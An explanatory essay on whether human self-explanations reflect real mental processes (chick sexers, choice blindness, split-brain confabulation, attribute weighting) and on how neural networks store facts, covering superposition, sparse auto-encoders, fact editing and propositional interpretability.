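*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how much experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation and compared what they said with a full list of steps compiled by interviewing three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In separate interviews, the same experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer started using cognitive task analysis techniques.

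Three surgeons is a very small sample, and they may have skipped some steps because they thought any trainee would know them. Those steps would be Collins's relational knowledge, which is easy to state once somebody asks. But the full list also came from interviews, so it can't include anything that none of the surgeons could report, and the true gap might be larger. An expert's prompted answers may also be wrong, as people's explanations of their own choices sometimes are, and counting steps against a list wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

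Specialists have done most interviewing of this kind. Militello (2026), looking back on more than 30 years of it, describes a simplified set of methods published in 1998 for people with no training in cognitive psychology. Practitioners have since adapted these methods to many fields, and Militello has used cognitive task analysis to develop training in recognising sepsis.

### The chick sexers

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, so they don't waste feed on males, which will never lay. Professional chick sexers do this by squeezing open the chick's vent and glancing for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, which they call the bead. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that they often claim to just see a male or a female, with no idea how they decide.

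Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in each of 18 photographs. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched this difference for Carlson, who agreed that it was what mattered. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed could remember seeing a simple diagram during their training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check the results.

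Biederman and Shiffrar then showed the photographs to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks, and asked them to tell the males from the females. About half then read a single sheet explaining where to find the bead and what shape to look for, which took about a minute. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a different order. The novices started at 60.5% correct, and those who read the sheet rose to 84%. Those without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers scored 72%.

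This doesn't mean that a minute's reading makes someone better than a professional. The professionals reported getting over 99% right at work, at around 960 chicks an hour. The photographs came from an article about rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. Weighting the results by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The novices also hadn't learned how to hold and open the chick, which takes a good deal of dexterity.

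The novices' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Before the novices read the sheet, they and the professionals found quite different pictures difficult (the correlation across pictures was 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the two groups were now using much the same information. The professionals probably use other information too. They reached 95% accuracy in two or three months, by their own estimate, and then spent years learning rare types whose beads don't have the usual shape. Biederman and Shiffrar think the professionals recognise these types one by one, and suggest that an album of labelled pictures would make them faster to learn as well.

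The skill could be explained on one sheet of paper, at least for the common types, though the people who had it often called it inexplicable. But the explanation was hard to find. Biederman had puzzled over a published figure of these same photographs, on and off, for almost twenty years, and couldn't see what distinguished the males from the females until Carlson showed him where to look.

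## When people explain their choices, are they reporting or guessing?

Chick sexers often admit that they have no idea how they decide. But people usually give reasons for ordinary choices, such as taking a job or buying a coat, without hesitation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such explanations are mostly guesses.

Nisbett and Wilson held that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause, using theories shared by those around them. A man who enjoyed a party says that he liked the guests, because that is a common reason for enjoying parties. He may well be right, but a stranger who knew only that the man's worst enemies weren't there could have made the same guess.

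Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much about themselves that others don't, such as what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They doubted only that people can observe how one of these things leads to another. An acquaintance of theirs was sure he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but that does not explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

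### Four identical pairs of stockings

Their most famous evidence came by accident from a supposed consumer survey, in which they had been trying to influence shoppers with smells. In one version, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Asked whether it could have affected them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or were talking to a madman.

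Newell and Shanks, repeating an argument that two critics had made in 1978, think these shoppers may have been right. People usually look along a row from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and switches to the new pair if it is no worse. If the stockings are identical, the shopper always ends up with the rightmost pair. The shopper has judged quality and says so. Position mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

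In a related objection, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and introspection with reasoning about the decision afterwards. A shopper might be aware of comparing the fabrics without knowing that the order of comparison would determine the choice.

These objections support the view that the shoppers were aware of what they were doing, but they don't make the explanations good. The chosen pair was no better than the others, so praising its knit didn't explain why a shopper chose it over them. People who ask "why did you choose that?" generally want to know what made the difference. Still, nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings one at a time, so the study can't show that they were unaware of doing so.

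Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answer (Tide, in this case) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. As Nisbett and Wilson admitted, those may have been partial causes too, since most students who saw the pairs still gave some other answer.

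In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Most then thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Before giving this hint, Maier had shown some people one he knew to be useless, a weight twirling on a cord. Every one of them credited the twirling weight, which looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, and denied that the swaying cord had played any part.

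### Would a stranger have said the same?

If people work out their reasons from shared theories, strangers who know only the outline of the situation should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in whether they mentioned that she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each of these five factors had affected each rating. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing ratings from readers of different versions. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgments.

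The correlations were as follows (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none):

| Quality rated | Readers' explanations and strangers' guesses | Readers' explanations and real effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the strangers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. The readers were wrong about the other three ratings, in much the same way as the strangers. These shared errors are better evidence of guessing than the shared success, because people who introspected accurately would also have agreed with one another, but they wouldn't have made the strangers' mistakes.

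These results distinguish *faithful* reports, which match what the person did, from *grounded* reports, which are also caused by the process they describe. The explanations of the intelligence ratings were faithful. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that psychologists credit people with awareness only when they explain themselves better than an outsider can. This is a test for *privileged access*, meaning information about one's own inner states that an outside observer could not get.

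The experiment is weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation compares only five averages, and averages can hide individual readers who knew exactly what had swayed them. Critics soon reanalysed the data with different statistics and concluded that the readers did have some access to their reasons. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. This line of research had largely stalled by the late 1980s. Part of the reason was that nobody could say what a genuinely introspective answer would look like, so researchers had nothing to compare the suspect answers with.

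### Explaining what the other hand did

Experimenters did know the right answer in some studies of brain surgery patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech, and it sees what is to the right of the point they are looking at. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed a "split-brain" patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half of the brain mainly controls, chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the half that could speak had seen only the claw. When asked about his choices, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out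 the chicken shed.

*Confabulation* is a sincere but invented account of one's own reasons, processes or states. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain, even in healthy people, contains an "interpreter" that makes up a running explanation of whatever the person does.

This evidence is limited because very few split-brain patients have taken part in such experiments, and P.S. was unusual even among them because the right half of his brain understood a good deal of language. It is also uncertain how completely the operation separates the two halves. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report, by speaking or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view and roughly where it was, although they couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides. Gazzaniga and other researchers replied that one half may pick up cues from the other,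 such as small movements. If the standard account of P.S. is correct, he made a sensible guess because the speaking half of his brain lacked the information it needed, which doesn't show that people guess when the information is available.

### Defending a choice nobody made

P.S.'s mistake was easy to spot because the experimenters controlled what each half of his brain saw. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to make such mistakes similarly easy to spot in healthy people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then turned both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and on some rounds the participant had to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter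 instead slid over a second card hidden behind the chosen photograph, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

Participants noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 such rounds, or 13%. In interviews afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and eventually let anyone who had become suspicious sort through the photographs. Even including swaps identified in the interviews, participants caught no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces were hardly alike than when they were fairly similar. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

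People who had missed a swap explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Some praised features that only this face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. A few instead described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by saying that they had liked a woman's smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Many answers, such as those about a nose or a personality, were too general to classify because they could apply to either face. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

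Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 people and encouraged half of them to keep talking for up to a minute. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. One who missed a swap admired the woman's "generous nose", and another said she looked like a good friend. The researchers used word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to compare 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real choices. They found very few differences.

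Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows that the way an explanation sounds is no guide to whether it is true. A listener couldn't have told the invented reasons from the real ones, and apparently the speakers couldn't either. The experiment doesn't establish that people also invent their reasons for real choices, which the researchers mention as a "radical reading" of their results. The participants answered with the wrong photograph in front of them, and may simply have looked at it and said what was nice about it. They might have given a truer answer a few seconds earlier, before the swap. Missing the swap also doesn't always mean that nothing registered. The researchers expect that people would have caught more swaps if asked to pick out the right face each time, and that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had known they were being tested on detection.

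### Thinking aloud

In the choice blindness and stocking studies, researchers questioned people after they had chosen. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the timing and wording of a question largely determine whether the answer can be trusted. They proposed that people can reliably report what they are attending to, meaning whatever is in their short-term memory at that moment. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 aloud might say, "Seventeen twenties are 340, four seventeens are 68, so 408." The speaker is already using these numbers in the calculation and only has to say them.

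Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal reporting. At the first, people say something that is already in words. At the second, they put something else into words, such as an image, which takes extra work but no new information. At the third, they have to select information or infer it. Questions about motives often belong at this level, because people may never have attended to their motives and so have to work out an answer. The question "how did you do these tasks?" also belongs there when it comes at the end of a long session, because the person has to summarize many occasions they only half remember. Long practice makes people more likely to have to infer their answers, as it may have done for the surgeons who taught the emergency airway operation.

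On this view, the inaccurate answers that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from asking people for information they had never attended to. This refutes less than it seems to, because Nisbett and Wilson had already granted that people know the intermediate results of their thinking, and that their own studies couldn't show what people might report if interrupted in the middle of a decision. The two pairs of researchers really disagree about how much of a decision consists of such results. They make up most of mental arithmetic, for example, but there may be hardly any involved in liking a face.

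Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to tell a recollection from an inference. A person's mere agreement that they broke a problem into smaller goals is poor evidence that they did, because agreeing is easy. But if they can immediately name the goals, and the goals fit the moves they made, it is hard to see how they could do so without remembering them.

### How much did the kitchen matter?

Many decisions involve trading off several features, and researchers can check people's explanations of these decisions against a long series of their choices. Psychologists call the importance a person gives to each feature its *weight*, a term unrelated to the weights in a neural network. Early results were discouraging. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the weights the brokers said they used correlated at only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their decisions.

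Newell and Shanks think the method of questioning was partly to blame. The brokers had to put numbers on their habits only once, after a long series of judgments. People often do better when they only have to recognise their own approach. In another study, family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of the weights inferred from different doctors' decisions and picked the three they thought closest to their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

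Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, identified a further problem with the older work. It assumed that everyone chooses by scoring each option on every feature and adding up the scores:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on one feature, from 0 to 1, and each w is that feature's weight. Suppose a tenant gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 0.415 for A and 0.405 for B, so the tenant slightly prefers A. But people often simplify. Someone who counts size and kitchen equally gets 0.7 for A and 1.2 for B, and chooses B. Others consider a single feature, or note only which home is better on each one. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants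 used the full calculation. Researchers who assume everyone does so will infer the wrong weights for the rest, and may then wrongly conclude that those people have poor self-knowledge.

Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described in a table of nine features. They then reported how much each feature had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights with the stated ones. The correlation, calculated for each person and then averaged, was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people in the home studies had relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving out everyone who did so lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified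 the whole combination correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for, and gave the outside observers much more information. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people know something about their own choices that isn't apparent from the choices themselves. They might remember the process, or have private theories about what sort of homes they like. The second explanation looks less likely, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but the researchers don't rule it out.

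These figures were higher than decision scientists expected. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and senior academics gave the lowest predictions. But the task made self-knowledge fairly easy. The features had labels, participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them to notice how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it. Farber (2026) found much lower agreement for food. Only 12.9% of 471 people gave top priorities that matched the ones inferred from their choices. However, Farber inferred those priorities from 27 choices per person, and simulations by Morris and colleagues suggest that measuring nine weights accurately takes many more. Researchers have since run a version of the homes experiment on language models.

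*Better tests of consciousness are needed*, a reply to Newell and Shanks, points out that people may know afterwards which factors influenced a decision without having been conscious of those factors when they made it. Sher and Winkielman (2014) add that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people can sometimes use information without being able to report it. The first point matters less to someone who mainly wants an accurate report than to a theorist of consciousness.

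### Which explanations deserve trust

People are most reliable about what they had in mind as they decided, especially if the question names those things and comes soon afterwards. A tenant who compared kitchens can say roughly how much the kitchens mattered. People are much worse at noticing influences that nobody thinks of as reasons. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to help. When asked about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", participants always said that the presence of others had made no difference. People who only read about the experiments also thought it made no difference.

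Perception and movement are harder still to report on, because what people say may draw on different information from what they do. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, describe experiments in which people judged the steepness of a hill. They overestimated it when they said how steep it was, and joggers overestimated it even more after a long run. But when they set a tilting board to match the slope by hand, they were accurate whether or not they were tired. Asking more carefully might not have made their verbal estimates more accurate.

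People can also explain a choice correctly because someone taught them the rule they used. For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to describe their own judgments fairly well. An admissions officer's explanation is useful as long as she follows the policy she was taught. If she starts to favour applicants whose files she reads after lunch, she will probably still explain her decisions by describing the policy.

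People's confidence does little to help tell these cases apart. Of the participants who missed every swapped photograph, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. In the experiments on homes and films, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest.

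## In what form does a neural network hold what it knows?

Neural networks generally hold what they know in a *distributed representation*, in which each item is spread over many weights or units, and each of these helps store many items. Researchers therefore can't simply look up a fact in a network, even though they can print out every weight and record every activation. A network with four weights is enough to show how this kind of storage works.

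### Three facts in four weights

Suppose a tiny network has to remember the answers to three questions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each question reaches the network as a list of four numbers, called its *key*:

| Question | Key | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are bats mammals? | k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | +1 |
| Are spiders insects? | k₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | −1 |
| Are penguins birds? | k₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | +1 |

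To store the facts, multiply each key by its answer and add up the results. This gives the network's four weights:

w = k₁ − k₂ + k₃ = (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5)

To ask a question, multiply each weight by the matching number in the key, and add up the four products. For the spiders this gives

0.25 − 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −1

which is the stored "no". The keys for bats and penguins both return +1. The method works because the keys are perpendicular. Multiplying two different keys together in this way gives 0, and multiplying a key by itself gives 1, so the facts that nobody asked about cancel out.

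Each weight combines contributions from more than one fact. The second weight, 1.5, is the sum of 0.5 from each of the three. Changing the answer about spiders to yes would change all four weights, to (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), but the network would still give the same answers about bats and penguins.

Anyone who has a key can get its answer with four multiplications. Someone who has only the weights could try all 16 keys made of halves and minus halves. Six of them, the three real keys and their negatives, return exactly +1 or −1. For example, −k₂ returns +1, so the searcher can't tell a "no" under one key from a "yes" under its negative, and nothing in the numbers connects either of them with spiders. Unused keys can also mislead. The key (1, 1, −1, 1)/2 returns 1.5, which looks like an emphatic yes, but nobody stored anything under it. If keys had 1,000 numbers instead of four, there would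 be about 10³⁰¹ of them to try. This is one reason why a full account of a real network takes so much more work than the answer to one question.

Large language models seem to store many facts in a similar way. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes research that treats a model's factual knowledge as a store of keys and values. The store is mainly in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with layers that bring in information from earlier words. In a real model, the key is a pattern of activations, such as the one that "Eiffel Tower" produces, and the value is another pattern rather than a yes or no. These studies consistently find that trained models store facts about as efficiently as theory allows.

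### More features than units

Four weights have room for only four perpendicular keys. Real networks fit in more by letting their patterns overlap slightly. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a mention of Paris, and *superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, or units.

Two units can hold three features, for example, if each feature has its own pattern of activations:

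- Paris: (1, 0)
- tennis: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sarcasm: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, these patterns point in three directions, equally far apart. If a text is only about tennis, the two units have the activations −0.5 and 0.87. Reading them with the tennis pattern, as with a key, gives 1. The patterns for Paris and sarcasm each give −0.5, so if the network treats negative readings as zero, only tennis registers. If the text mentions both Paris and tennis, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those two features reads as only about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well when few features are present at once. This is usually true of text, since most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects.

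The drawback is that the units no longer mean anything by themselves. A researcher who watched only the first unit would see it rise for Paris and fall for tennis and sarcasm, which have nothing in common. This is why single units in real networks rarely have one meaning.

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to undo superposition. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues took the internal state of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, at a middle layer, where each token was represented by a list of over 10,000 numbers. They trained a second network, a *sparse auto-encoder*, to rewrite this list as one of 34 million numbers, with only around 100 active at a time, and then to reconstruct the original from it. Just under half of the 34 million units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though this was judged by Claude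 itself. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

Templeton and colleagues' results support the idea that a model can hold far more features than it has units, but 34 million is the size they chose for their auto-encoder, not the number of features in Claude. The auto-encoder's catalogue of features was also incomplete and slightly imprecise. It had units for only just over half of London's boroughs, and other bridges could activate its Golden Gate Bridge unit.

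### Does such a network believe anything?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether a system that stores its knowledge like this could have beliefs at all. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* argues that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

They argued that beliefs, as ordinarily understood, are separate states, each with its own meaning and able to affect what a person does independently of the others. They called this *propositional modularity*. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and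 either fact would show that the butler is lying. People assume that there is a true answer to which fact Clouseau actually used, even if the answer is that he used both.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify 16 statements as true or false. Ten were true ("Dogs have fur") and six were false ("Fish have legs"). Each statement went in as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. These 16 inputs fed four middle units, which fed a single output unit, for a total of 68 connections. They stopped training once the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified two new statements correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

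Many of the weights play a part in every judgment the network makes, and each weight helps encode many statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a role in a particular judgment. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no separate part held the new fact. The two networks also shared no feature of their units and weights that made both count as "believing" that dogs have fur.

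Critics replied that the activations of the four middle units might serve as beliefs, since each statement produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern exists only while the network is processing that statement, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. Critics also suggested that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate enough to count as beliefs. The same weights produce all of them, so nobody could say that one was active on a given occasion while another was not.

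The most promising reply is that the network may store its facts separately in a way that isn't obvious. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet a programmer who knows the system can still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one.

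The four-weight network has such a code. Adding k₂ to its weights gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which still returns +1 for bats and penguins but returns 0 for spiders. Like Henry, the network has lost one fact and kept the rest. We can also identify which fact produced an answer, because when someone asks about bats, the facts about spiders and penguins each contribute exactly zero. So distributed storage doesn't by itself rule out separate beliefs. This network has tidy keys because someone chose them, though, and experiments would have to show whether trained networks have anything similar.

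Everyday talk about belief probably doesn't describe how beliefs are stored, either. Someone who says that Henry knows where his keys are may mean only that he will go to the refrigerator to get them when he wants to drive. Clouseau's case is harder to explain away like this, because which belief he used depends on what happened in his head, not on what he would do.

### Davies's three conditions

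Martin Davies, also writing in 1990, asked a more modest question, which was whether networks can have tacit knowledge of a rule or fact. By the definition that Budding takes from Davies, this needs some structure inside the system that produces the behaviour, but not a written-out rule. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies set three conditions:

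- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are sentences about sights and the names of cities.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that share a meaning go through a shared mechanism. A single internal structure, which Davies called a causal common factor, should be responsible for "Paris" whenever the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower, however the sentence puts it.
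- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs have some property in common inside the network, such as one pattern of activation, that sends them all to that mechanism.

The second condition rules out a network that has only memorised each sentence with its ending. Such a network might give the same answers as one that uses a shared mechanism, but an experimenter could distinguish them by damaging the part that produces one answer about the Eiffel Tower. The other answers about the tower would change only if they depended on the same part.

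Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ a little from those in "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern is present every time the network represents coffee. He argued that without a shared pattern, the network isn't guaranteed to use the same mechanism each time.

Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which may be enough to send them through the same mechanism. The four-weight network shows why that is plausible. If a differently worded question about spiders has the key (0.6, −0.4, 0.5, −0.5), which is close to k₂, the weights return −0.8, which is still clearly a no. Budding seems right on this point, because Davies's third condition matters only as a way to secure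 the second, and near matches can secure it too.

Budding's evidence on whether language models meet the second condition comes mainly from experiments in which researchers located a fact in a model's weights and changed it.

### Finding and changing a single fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2022, using a method called *causal tracing*. They gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and put back the original activations a piece at a time to see which of them restored the answer. Apart from the activations just before the output, those in the middle layers mattered most, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers there store the fact.

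They next changed the fact. In the four-weight network, changing an answer means adding a multiple of its key:

new w = w + (new answer − old answer) × k

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, makes a similar change to one MLP layer of a real model, so that the key for the Eiffel Tower returns a value that leads to "Rome". The edited model then answered that the tower was in Rome even when the question was reworded, and recommended flying to Rome to see it. The edit left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor, but notes that some edits failed to carry over to other wordings and some affected unrelated facts.

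Later studies have made it less clear where a model stores a fact. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers where causal tracing had located the fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation. They gave two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". They replaced the activations in the layers they left out with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the answer changed to "English", they had left out too many layers.

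Several layers were necessary for most facts, and these often weren't adjacent. Most facts also had at least one backup route through a different set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any stage the name must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

By contrast, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, 2026) found single units that strongly affect a model's recall of facts about particular people and places. For each of 200 well-known names, they looked for the unit in the model Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and steadily. When they reversed the activation of the unit for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely moved. Of the 200 units, 131 passed this kind of test.

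The researchers also replaced the names in questions with an X and switched on the unit for the missing name. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. With the matching unit on, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next words 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on a unit for someone else. The same unit usually responded to misspellings of a name, and sometimes to its form in other languages. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they tried.

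A single one of these units gives access to many facts about a person, so the units don't show that each fact has its own place. In the terms of the four-weight network, Yona and colleagues seem to have found something more like a key than a stored answer. If so, their results are compatible with those of Hochman and colleagues, since a name could have a compact key while the facts about that person are spread over many layers.

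Changing a model's answer about a fact is easier than getting its other answers to reflect the change. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of three editing methods, each used to make 100 changes to facts about well-known subjects. With two of the methods, the change always carried over to another name for the same subject, and with the third it did so 13% of the time. But the models' answers correctly reflected the logical consequences of a change only 19% to 26% of the time. If an edit gives a singer a new mother, for instance, her brother should normally get the same one. This result would be expected if related facts have separate keys. In the four-weight network, a new answer about whether spiders are insects would have no effect on a stored answer about how many legs they have.

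Some edits seem to tie a name to a word, largely regardless of what a sentence says about them, rather than change a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions. After an edit that makes a model name English as someone's mother tongue, the model still tends to answer "English" when asked which language is *not* that person's mother tongue.

The original knowledge also survives editing. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single mask that blocks a small part of the network. It undid over 80% of the edits used to develop it and 70% of edits that were not. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), the consensus among researchers by October 2026 was that edits generalise extremely poorly, though the paper raises the possibility that the usual editing method is the cause.

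These failures weaken but don't refute Budding's case, which depends on edits carrying over to other questions with the same meaning. If an edit overrides the old fact without removing it, its failures are better evidence about the editing method than about how the model stored the fact.

### Keeping a log of beliefs

Even a perfect method of this kind would deal with one fact at a time, and someone would have to choose it in advance. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be.

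Chalmers argues that a list of a system's active concepts doesn't show which proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one. So Chalmers would like researchers to build a *thought logger*, a program that takes in the details of an AI system's computation and lists the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

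This proposal doesn't require each belief to have its own part of the network. Chalmers is willing to use words like "belief" and "goal" loosely enough to cover even a thermostat, which represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has a target of 70. Ramsey and colleagues could object that this changes the subject, but a loose sense of "belief" may be enough to predict what a system will do.

Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, which a system has even when it isn't using them. In a neural network, the activations hold the occurrent attitudes and the weights hold the dispositional ones. A complete log of the dispositional attitudes is probably impossible, because a system that believes Paris is in France arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that Paris is in France or the moon is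 made of cheese. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or searching for attitudes that meet a chosen description.

Probes can extract some propositions from a network's activations. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board, so it was evidently using the information. But the researchers needed a separate probe for each proposition, and they could train the probes only because they knew the true position of every piece.

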